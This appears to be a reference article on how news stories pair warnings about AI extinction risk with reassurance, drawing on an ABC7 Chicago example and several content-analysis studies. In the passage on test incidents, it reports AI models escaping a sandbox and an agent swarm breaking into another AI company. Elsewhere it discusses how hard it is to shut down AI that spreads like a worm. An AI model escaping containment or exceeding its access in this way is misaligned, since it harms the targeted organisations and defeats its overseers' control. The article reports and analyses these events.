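# Reassurance in news about AI risk and its effect on public concern

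## What counts as reassurance in a story about AI risk?

Reassurance framing pairs a warning with a reason to worry less. In news about artificial intelligence (AI), the warning is usually that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The reassurance might be that systems capable of this are a long way off, or that today's systems are too limited to do much harm. Media researchers use "frame" to mean the choice of what to stress in a story, whom to quote and how to describe the issue, so two reporters with the same notes can frame a story in opposite ways.

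Stories about AI risk often mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. They also often mention existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

### One story, taken apart

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry issued a wave of warnings about AI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8, saying that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On September 14, the reporter Sarah Schulte asked two local academics about the risk for ABC7 Chicago's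 *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026). The story is short, and most of its sentences have one identifiable purpose.

| Place in the story | Content | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Concerns about humanity's demise are "overblown, but caution is warranted" | Reassurance, then a partial retreat from it |
| First sentence | Some of AI's creators and some lawmakers want a slowdown and more regulation | Warning, by implication only |
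| Second sentence | Local experts think fears of an "imminent threat to humanity" are "largely exaggerated" | Reassurance |
| Hank Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago | "I don't think we're in a place where AI by itself poses a threat" | Reassurance about the present |
| Hoffmann, next | A slowdown would give people time to study what to do when AI writes software faster than humans can verify it | A response that could help |
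| Hoffmann, later | Someone with malicious intent could use AI to attack critical infrastructure | Warning about misuse |
| Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University | Some existing laws already address aspects of the technology | Reassurance about control |
| Linna, next | Most experts would say "we're many breakthroughs away" from a threatening AGI | Reassurance about time |
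| Last sentence | Both experts want the potential benefits discussed too | Change of subject |

Schulte names and quotes the people who reassure and gives their titles, but refers to those who warn only as "some AI leaders" and quotes none of them. Readers therefore learn about the fear mainly by hearing that it is exaggerated. The experts' claims are also narrower than the headline. Hoffmann rejects "the cinematic version" and speaks of AI acting "by itself", which does not rule out the human attacker he goes on to describe.

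### The 2023 statement

Much of the coverage since 2023 has reacted, directly or not, to a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on May 30 of that year. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, quotes the organizers' preamble, which said the aim was to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise.

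The sentence gives no date or probability for extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also left reporters with obvious follow-up questions, which critics were ready to answer. The fourth sentence of the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reads "But others say the fears are overblown." One of those others was Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio.

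Researchers have since tried to map the positions in this argument. Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues described four narratives about generative AI in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, which University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) lists:

- the existential risk narrative, on which future AI could escape human control with catastrophic results;
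- the effective accelerationist narrative, on which fast development is worth its minimal risks;
- the narrative of real, immediate societal risks, such as deepfakes and environmental damage;
- the balanced narrative, which calls for governing both the immediate and the existential risks.

According to the Hertie School, where one of the five works, the group argues that such narratives may reflect commercial or political interests and can skew policy agendas.

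These four describe whole outlooks, but a single reassuring quotation in a news story rarely commits the speaker to one. The six kinds of reassurance below therefore classify individual statements. These categories are provisional and were devised for this reference, not taken from an established scheme, and many real quotations fit two of them.

### Six kinds of reassurance

Distance is the claim that dangerous AI is far off. Linna's "many breakthroughs away" is one example. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the same claim when it says AI firms are "not very close" to a system that could threaten people. It concedes that this cuts against an industry consensus of a few years, and adds that the risk "must eventually be faced". Such claims are often vague about time, since a number of breakthroughs can't be converted into a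 number of years. They also depend on what kind of AI is being forecast. For a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, covered in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organization AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to outperform a human on every possible task. That is a much harder standard than many uses of "AGI", so a forecaster who has it in mind will naturally give a later date.

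Incapacity, the "current AI is dumb" argument, concerns the present. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, put it clearly when he told the BBC in 2023 that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise." *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean-language article, reports that LeCun was still making the argument in October 2026, when he told an audience in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Such a claim can be true when it is made without indicating what AI will be able to do three years later. It sounds like distance, the claim that AI will not do this soon, and speakers often move from one to the other, but the second follows from the first only if progress is slow.

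Control covers assurances that someone can switch the system off, or that laws and officials are keeping it safe. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the 2023 statement by saying he wanted people to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". In September 2026, President Donald Trump said the control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026).

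Whether an AI can be switched off depends heavily on which system the speaker means. In *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), an Agence France-Presse explainer published by RTL Today, the computer scientist Hussein Abbass called an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralized system wholly under its operator's control. Shutdown becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. Nicolas Papernot, a security researcher at the University of Toronto, gave the example of AI spreading a computer worm, where defenders would have to stop every copy "device by device by device". Papernot also said that cutting off computing power would halt the legitimate services that run on it.

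Some critics discount the source of a warning instead of addressing the danger. The most familiar way is to call the warning marketing. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Three years later, Serazio (2026) made the same charge in a headline, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Critics also question a source's judgment or funding. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Critics of the AI Impacts survey pointed to its funding from groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes.

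A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that a warning is false. The charge that warnings are marketing also fits an executive raising money better than it fits Coxon, who had just quit.

Priority statements are claims that AI's present harms deserve more attention than extinction, and that talk of extinction distracts from them. Ball (2026) makes this argument in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that the greatest risks come "not from the tech, but from the people who ...". The Brookings writer granted that highly capable AI "could pose extreme risks" but still ranked other harms as more urgent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that present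 and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since tested the distraction claim and rejected it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

It is debatable whether ranking one AI risk above another reassures anyone. Franzen, for example, is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill" other people. A reader persuaded by this may worry less about extinction but just as much about AI overall.

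Finally, a story can reassure readers by noting that the alarming event happened in a test. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and reached the open internet. A swarm of about 700 AI agents then hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face. In ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), the reporter Max Zahn noted that this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta all involved "the intentional removal of safeguards". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun gave a more comforting explanation and blamed leaky sandboxes. The point about safeguards is relevant, because the public does not normally use models without them. But although the incident began as a test, it ended in a real break-in at a real company.

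None of the six alone amounts to saying that the danger is unreal. People who do say that use other words. LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about extinction. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged the warning itself, telling Zahn that he had not "seen a compelling argument of how it could materially happen". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denied one scenario with a 2030 deadline and told readers that the television host "doesn't need to worry about that particular scenario, and that you don't either". In the post's subtitle, he affirmed that AI carries "many real risks".

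Mixing kinds of reassurance makes a passage sound stronger than its parts. Narayanan's remark to the BBC used "as a result" to join a claim about incapacity to one about priority. The summary line of Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) combines discounting (insiders warn of extinction to attract investment) with priority (the fantasy hides the damage AI already does). A reader could accept both claims and still not know how likely the catastrophe is.

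### Context, false reassurance and efficacy

A statement that lowers alarm may simply be correct. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on research priorities for AI, and some news outlets ran it under doomsday headlines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) pointed out that the letter was mild and largely optimistic. This description was accurate, and readers who calmed down after learning it were right to do so.

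False reassurance is an untrue statement, or a true one that leads readers to a conclusion it does not support. Soon after the 2015 article appeared, its writer added a note admitting to having underplayed the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence. The article also quotes Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubting that computers would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians". He hedged this doubt, and it was reasonable at the time. But by October 2026, even LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software when he argued in Seoul that AI mostly replays human knowledge. Repeating Selman's doubt today without its date would therefore be false reassurance, even though the quotation is genuine.

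Efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can help bring it about, is easier to confuse with reassurance because both can make a frightening story more bearable. Hoffmann encourages this belief when he talks about using a slowdown to study unsolved problems, since he acknowledges the problems and names something people could do about them. In 2023 Sunak and Hendrycks both spoke of "guardrails". Sunak had met the companies to discuss them and wanted the public reassured, which gave people a reason to leave the matter to others. Hendrycks gave them a reason to press for action by saying that it was "not too early" to build guardrails and that the world had cooperated before, on nuclear war. Komando (2026) rejects the reassurance of an off switch in the headline, *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan*, and promises "what you can do about it" directly underneath.

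### Where the reassurance goes

Placement can change the impression without changing a fact. Schulte's story has a sentence that opens with the AI leaders' warning in a "While" clause and closes on the academics who disagree. Here it is in shortened form, followed by the same sentence reversed:

- While some AI leaders warn of serious consequences, some academics disagree.
- While some academics disagree, some AI leaders warn of serious consequences.

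Both versions report the same dispute, but the main clause comes last and gets the emphasis, so the first version stresses the academics' view and the second stresses the warning. Moving the disagreement to the last paragraph would have a stronger effect, since anyone who stopped reading early would miss it.

Headlines can emphasize either the warning or the reassurance. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives Hubinger's estimate without any reassurance. The BBC led with extinction in 2023 and put Sunak's reassurance near the end, while ABC7 Chicago led with the reassurance. Both stories include a warning and an expert who calls it overblown, but people who saw only the headlines would get opposite ideas of what experts think.

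## How often does AI coverage alarm readers, and how often does it reassure them?

Only a count of many stories can show whether ones like ABC7 Chicago's are typical. Several published counts of AI news suggest that warnings of human extinction appear in only a small share of it. Shortly before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, leading US newspapers wrote far more about AI's limits than about any danger to humanity. Coverage turned more negative after the release. But nobody appears to have counted how often an article contains both a warning and a reassurance, which would show how common reassurance framing is.

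### How a content analysis works

A content analysis sorts many texts by fixed rules and counts what they contain. Its results depend first on which texts it includes. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with links to 1,218,058 online articles that matched AI keywords, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only links to national news sites (235,636), then only those to sites with a usable rating for political leaning (163,314). Because of paywalls and dead links, they could retrieve the text of only 42,853 articles, of which 16,312 reported a harm or risk from AI.

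The study reports that existential risks appear in 7.24% of articles, but that is a share of a subset of 16,312. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the AI articles the researchers could read. Quoting 7.24% as a share of all AI news makes extinction look more than twice as prominent as it was.

Coding rules tell the people sorting the texts (the coders) what to look for. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), eleven coders went through 2,594 articles from eight newspapers in the US, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They dropped those that only mentioned AI in passing, which left 1,588. For every interpretation of AI they found in the remaining articles, they recorded who expressed it and which of six frames it fitted. For some frames they also recorded a side, such as the euphoric or apocalyptic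 side of the "boon and bane" frame.

Two coders with the same rules can still disagree, so researchers have them label some of the same articles and calculate how far their agreement exceeds luck. A common form of the calculation is:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Zai's coders scored 0.70 on frames, which is what two coders would score if they agreed on 85% of articles when guessing would produce 50% agreement.

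Software can process far more articles than people can, but it makes different mistakes. Zai and colleagues analyzed the same articles with a program that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates their tone. Human coders found mostly favorable positions on AI's contribution to progress and its economic effects, while the program rated them mostly unfavorable. The program also identified politicians as the most frequent speakers, at 32.8% of the total, compared with 3.2% in the human count. It had counted named people who were the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were arguing anything. It mostly missed the journalists, who supplied 62.6% of the interpretations by the human count.

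Errors like these are especially troublesome for studies of reassurance. A program that classifies sentences by vocabulary will probably label "fears that AI will destroy humanity are exaggerated" as alarming, because of words like "fears" and "destroy".

Newer studies often use a large language model to do the sorting, and its output also needs checking. When Allaham's group compared GPT-4o's risk categories with those of human coders, the model scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The group reported only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the coders found. This rule limits missed cases but not wrongly included ones, so the 7.24% for existential risk may be somewhat high.

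### Before ChatGPT, papers stressed what AI couldn't do

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines this question in the most detail. It covers articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. The 208 articles selected had AI as a main subject in a news database and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, with agreement scores generally above 0.80.

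The most common complaint about AI, found in 53% of the articles, was that it didn't work well enough. Worries about power and regulation appeared in 27%, bias and inequality in 25%, and surveillance or privacy in 20%. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly ever appeared, and the articles that used them usually criticized them as unrealistic or as a source of hype.

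News coverage can criticize AI and reassure readers about its dangers in the same sentence, so a count of positive and negative articles won't detect the reassurance. Vicsek and colleagues classify shortcomings as a cost of AI, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy it, but the same shortcomings can comfort someone worried about extinction. A New York Times writer who called AI systems "clunky and erratic at times" was criticizing a product but also stating the premise of the "current AI is dumb" argument. A few articles even presented slow progress as good news because it left people with their jobs.

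About 90% of the articles concentrated on the present. The researchers argue that this can suggest AI will go on much as it is. If they're right, the coverage implied that dangerous AI is far off. This is an interpretation, because the researchers didn't question any readers. And 41% of the articles did compare the present with the future at some point, mostly to say that AI would get better.

Extravagant optimism, or hype, was rare and less common than disappointment. Most articles contained neither. When hype appeared, it was usually in a sentence or two from someone in the industry. The Wall Street Journal was the most favorable of the three papers but also ran pieces attacking AI hype.

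The tone of an article varied with the newspaper, and even more with the people it quoted:

| Articles | Number | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 37% | 46% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Quoting such people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
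| Quoting nobody with a stake | 41 | 71% | 12% |

A stake here doesn't have to be financial. University researchers who described their own systems counted too, and were also upbeat.

Quoting a developer does not necessarily set an article's tone. A reporter covering a product launch will probably call the developer and describe the benefits because both belong to that kind of story. Reporters can also challenge their sources in their own words. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

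In Vicsek's study, articles that quoted politicians mostly stressed costs (63%), as did those that quoted former tech employees (56%). The figure for activists was 88%, but only eight articles quoted them. Zai's group, however, found that politicians tended to speak favorably of AI. The studies covered different countries, and they also coded different things. Zai's group coded what each politician said, while Vicsek's group coded the whole article in which a politician appeared. A minister who promises that AI will bring growth may well be quoted in an article about why it needs regulating, so coding individual statements is better for studying reassurance.

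The Vicsek study provides limited evidence about reassurance. Its coders treated possible and certain harms alike, except for outcomes that an article called unlikely, and the published totals don't show how many articles raised a catastrophe in order to dismiss it. The study's age is a bigger problem. Its sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out and nearly a year before the 2023 extinction statement, so it covers a period when few reporters had any extinction warnings from industry leaders to balance.

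### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after. They used 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. A program labeled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. For example, the verb "warn" signals a warning, with a speaker and a topic.

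The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels, and references to risky situations nearly doubled.

The rise in danger-related articles may partly reflect more mentions of AI per article. The average rose from 9 before the launch to about 12 after it, and an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to include one about danger. But danger also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, so the extra mentions can't explain the whole rise. The danger labels also covered stories in which AI protects people, such as by catching criminals.

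To check whether AI was the source of the danger, two of the researchers read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other put it at 31% and 67.5%. This is the best evidence that coverage became more alarming.

But much of the new alarm was about fraud, cheating and abuse. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28–31% in the later period. That group probably includes most mentions of extinction, along with many vaguer worries.

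The number of articles changed far more than their tone. The sample contained 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 after. Based on the danger percentages, danger-related articles rose from roughly 50 a month to nearly 380. The true increase could be smaller, because the researchers found articles through Google Search, which may favor recent ones. Still, a regular reader would have seen many more frightening stories even if the typical story had stayed the same.

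The method is also poorly suited to finding reassurance because the program examined only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT. It would include a sentence in which experts warn about AI but miss the BBC's "But others say the fears are overblown," which mentions neither.

Roe and Perkins found that 37% of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023 carried a message of impending danger, the most common theme in their study (cited in Horváthová, 2025, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*).

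Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers on an "AI anxiety" index. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, although the negative share grew. The index rose by 10.59% overall, but it fell by 6.82% in national papers and rose by 61.41% in regional ones.

Those figures reflect more than fear, because the index combines nine features of a headline. These include mentions of danger, but also whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether it takes a human verb such as "thinks", and signs of clickbait such as question marks. A cheerful headline such as "Can a chatbot write your wedding speech?" could score quite high.

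The regional jump also partly reflects a change in how much each paper published about AI. Anxiety rose by between 16% and 60% at each of the regional papers whose changes Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss, but it rose by more than that across the regional group as a whole. One likely reason is that the Manchester Evening News, the most anxious of the ten papers, multiplied its output of AI headlines by 27, while La Voz de Galicia, the calmest, only doubled its output. This would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed its style.

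João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, studied coverage in the New York Times, the Netherlands' De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, describes a recurring message that AI's impact is unavoidable but its direction is uncertain. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate impacts. Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability served the interests of big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who resist how AI is being built and deployed. Such a story can be alarming without predicting extinction. It is also hard to place on a scale from positive to negative, because inevitability can make a technology sound exciting or menacing.

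### How much of it is about extinction?

In the 27-country study, 50.6% of the articles that reported harms or risks mentioned societal ones, such as job losses and political manipulation. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks ranked fifth of the six categories at 7.24%, ahead of environmental damage at 1.86%. An article could count toward more than one category.

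Existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least prominent in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning outlets, in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms compared with 6.8%.

The outlets differed more in what they worried about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, examined coverage in six countries, this time using categories compiled by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers. A fifth of US articles about AI harms fell into the category covering AI safety, failures and limitations. In that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak systems, such as a ChatGPT with no real moral compass and flimsy guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about systems powerful enough to cause extinction or escape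 human control.

These descriptions come from examples rather than counts, but they show that a single number for "AI safety" coverage can combine complaints that AI is too weak with fears that it is too powerful. Those two concerns have almost opposite implications for how worried a reader should be about extinction.

In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová looked more closely at news stories about AI and human extinction. A search of British newspapers for the six months after ChatGPT's launch found 423 articles, of which 196 discussed AI as a danger to humanity. Most of those mentioned the danger only in passing, and they ranged from endorsing the idea to attacking it.

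Horváthová then analyzed five of the 196 in detail. An essay in the Guardian called talk of extinction a distraction and a form of advertising, so it discounted the warning and ranked other problems above it. The headline of a Times article by two Oxford professors said that humans were still in control. The Independent's report on the 2023 extinction statement quoted its supporters and, on Horváthová's reading, did not question their motives. The Daily Mail used words like "sinister" and "catastrophic" and ended by suggesting that people give up developing AI altogether.

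The fifth article, from a Scottish newspaper, briefly mentioned an "existential threat" and then discussed regulation, disinformation and opportunities for Scottish industry. Horváthová saw this pattern in several of the five articles, where an influential person delivers the warning and the article then moves to another subject. Such stories give the warning less space than everything around it, without anyone having to call the fear exaggerated. The ABC7 Chicago story similarly closed on AI's potential benefits.

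Horváthová chose the five for variety, so they can't support percentage estimates. Horváthová also openly opposes coverage that concentrates on distant dangers. Still, at least two of the five offered very little reassurance, so it is not universal.

### Hype, alarm or caution?

Critics have accused the press of hyping AI, of scaring people about it and of being too negative. Studies of the coverage also seem to disagree, because they counted different things.

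| Study | Period | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | Full articles in three US dailies | More disappointment than hype, very little about extinction |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | Sentences naming AI on 18 free sites | More danger after ChatGPT |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 to May 2023 | Headlines in ten papers | More negative than before, but still mostly positive |
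| University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | Coverage in three papers on three continents | AI as unavoidable, with an uncertain direction |

Timing explains much of the difference between the two studies, because the first ends before most of the alarm that the second measured. The choice of outlets also matters, since the first study covers three newspapers that charge for subscriptions and the second excludes sites that require one. A study of headlines will miss reassurance that appears later in an article. Horváthová's British articles suggest it could also give too much weight to extinction, which can be the subject of a headline but take up very little of the text.

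The word "hype" also causes confusion. Vicsek's group uses it for grand optimism that coincides with a surge of coverage. But some scholars use "doomsday hype" for predictions that AI will soon be able to kill everyone, which also assume that AI will become enormously capable. A story can therefore be both hype and alarming. Disappointment with AI is bad news for investors but reassuring to anyone who fears an AI takeover.

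The caution in North American coverage of AI partly reflects how the region's press covers everything. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the lesson of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were more likely to teach caution, but they were also more negative in general. An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other regions. The share was higher still, at 40.8%, among articles from the same North American outlets that mentioned AI or matched the search by accident but were about something else.

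Piper and Pearman also found that North America's lead in cautionary lessons shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 once they adjusted for how negative each article was. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with other news. A warning about AI usually makes an article read as negative, so the adjustment removes some of the caution it is supposed to explain.

Chinese state-aligned media are at the far end of the range. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study that found their coverage full of pride and optimism, with almost no mention of risk, so their readers would have seen few warnings to be reassured about.

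None of these counts describes current news. Even the studies published in 2026 rely on older articles. Piper and Pearman's sample ends on September 9, 2024, and the newspaper articles and social media posts in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) also stop in 2024. No published count appears to cover 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the resignations, break-ins and extinction estimates of the summer and fall of 2026 made warnings more common in the news, or whether reassurance increased too.

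### How to count warnings and reassurance together

Zai and colleagues came closest to coding whether articles paired alarm with reassurance. They recorded the frame, side and speaker of each interpretation, and allowed any number of interpretations per article. They noticed that scientists often appeared alongside both grand claims about AI and reminders of its uncertainties and limits, and suggested that scientists' exaggerations "are also routinely relativized". This is very close to reassurance framing, but the grand claims were mostly hopeful. They didn't report how often an apocalyptic statement and a calming one occurred in the same article, which came first, or whether anyone responded. The articles they studied end just before ChatGPT's release.

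A study of how often warnings are paired with reassurance would have to start from articles that contain a warning of catastrophe and record the details in the table below for each one. The table uses the six kinds of reassurance from the previous section, and its last column is filled in for the ABC7 Chicago story.

| What to record | Possible codes | ABC7 Chicago, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
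| Warning | Who gives it, and whether the story quotes them | "Some AI leaders", not quoted |
| Type of reassurance | Distance, incapacity, control, discounting the source, priority, only a test | Distance, incapacity and control |
| Position | Headline, opening, middle or end; before or after the warning | Headline, and again in the second sentence |
| Speaker | Reporter, official, company, independent expert; any stake in the matter | Two named academics |
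| Match | Whether it answers the danger that the warning described | Unclear, since the story barely describes the danger |
| Reply | Whether the person who gave the warning responds | No |

Whether a reassurance addresses the warning it is paired with is probably the hardest of these to code. Coders who record only that an article has "both sides" would miss cases where the warning is about future AI and the reassurance is about today's AI.

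Some articles quote a critic who calls the danger exaggerated and then move on. Others also include a reply in which the researcher who gave the warning explains why the critic is wrong. Communication researchers treat these as different kinds of two-sided message, and later sections discuss how each affects readers.

Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. A random sample of 196 articles with a warning would be enough to estimate the share that also reassure to within about seven percentage points. Finding the articles would take the most work, because so few AI articles mention extinction. Horváthová's keyword search shows that this is manageable, although more than half of its results were irrelevant.

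A language model could do the first round of sorting. Before relying on it, researchers should test it on the sentences that are easiest to misread, such as those that repeat a frightening claim in order to reject it. They would also need the full text of each article, because the headline may not reflect a calming paragraph near the end.

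## Why do reporters add reassurance, and has it been accurate?

No study appears to have asked reporters why they put calming statements into stories about AI risk. Their reasons have to be inferred from essays, interviews and arguments between journalists, which show what the motives are but not how common each one is.

### Reasons for reassuring

Reporters probably don't add reassurance to attract readers, since following a warning with a calming quotation may well make a story less popular. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied coverage of technology for two decades, collected examples of alarming stories attracting readers. Steve Rose of the Guardian reported that "AI worst case scenarios" had drawn five times as many readers as "AI best case scenarios". Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the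 Financial Times website the day it came out.

The most ordinary reason is balance. Reporters learn to ask the other side for comment, and on AI risk the other side is easy to find. When experts are divided, a story that quotes only one camp misinforms its readers. John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in a 2023 *Q&A* that the Bulletin's story on that year's extinction statement simply reported the statement and mentioned that people had different "takes" on the dangers.

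In *The media reckons with AGI*, Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, points out that balanced reporting has failed before. Hashim recalls that the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made climate change was real and imminent, and that reporters then gave both sides for decades despite a scientific consensus. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers have reached no consensus about extinction, but it is a fair warning that reporters can keep giving both sides after experts largely agree.

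Some reporters are trying to correct company hype. The tech critic Max Read told CJR's *Q&A* (2025) that journalists should "put some distance between ourselves and the people in the industry". Read objected to the term AGI because it has no accepted, measurable definition, and because talk of AGI's arrival helps companies raise money. OpenAI had a particular interest in the term because its deal with Microsoft let it leave the agreement once its board declared AGI achieved.

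Gary Marcus complained about the same habit in *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*. In August 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that something like a "generally well-educated human" could be two or three years away. By 2025 he was talking mostly about 2026 or 2027, and Marcus found that interviewers repeated the new dates without asking about the old one. Checking a source's earlier forecasts is basic reporting, but Marcus was a little unfair to the 2023 forecast. Amodei had described a model that would seem well educated in a conversation of an hour or so, which is much less than AGI.

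Journalists also have personal reasons for doubt. Camille Bromley, who interviewed Read, wondered whether writers are reflexively skeptical of AI because they don't want it to replace them. Read added that anyone with 20 years in the business had lived through two waves of tech money disrupting it, neither of which had helped. That explains why a reporter might distrust a company's promises, but it isn't evidence of what the company's models can do.

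Reporters also add reassurance to distance their coverage from science fiction. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica told Weiss-Blatt that films had "primed and conditioned" everyone to expect an AI takeover. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars thought that stories of superintelligence and doom distracted the public from what AI could actually do. The gap between those stories and the technology was much wider then, and a danger isn't less likely because it has appeared in a film. By October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) were telling Associated Press readers in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that loss of control, "once the stuff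 of science fiction", was emerging as a more pressing concern.

Finally, some writers want to prevent panic or keep attention on present harms, and they often give both reasons. A Gizmodo piece argued that fatalism about chatbots won't help with their actual risks. The ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blamed both the doomsayers and the reporters who invite them to speak.

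### Is the coverage too calm or too alarmed?

Hashim wrote at the end of 2024 that most journalists respond to AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and treat it as a marketing stunt. Four months later Read described almost the opposite, writing that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". Ezra Klein of the New York Times had just reported that people in AI labs and government expected AGI within two or three years. Kevin Roose, also of the Times, had written that most people were underestimating what was happening.

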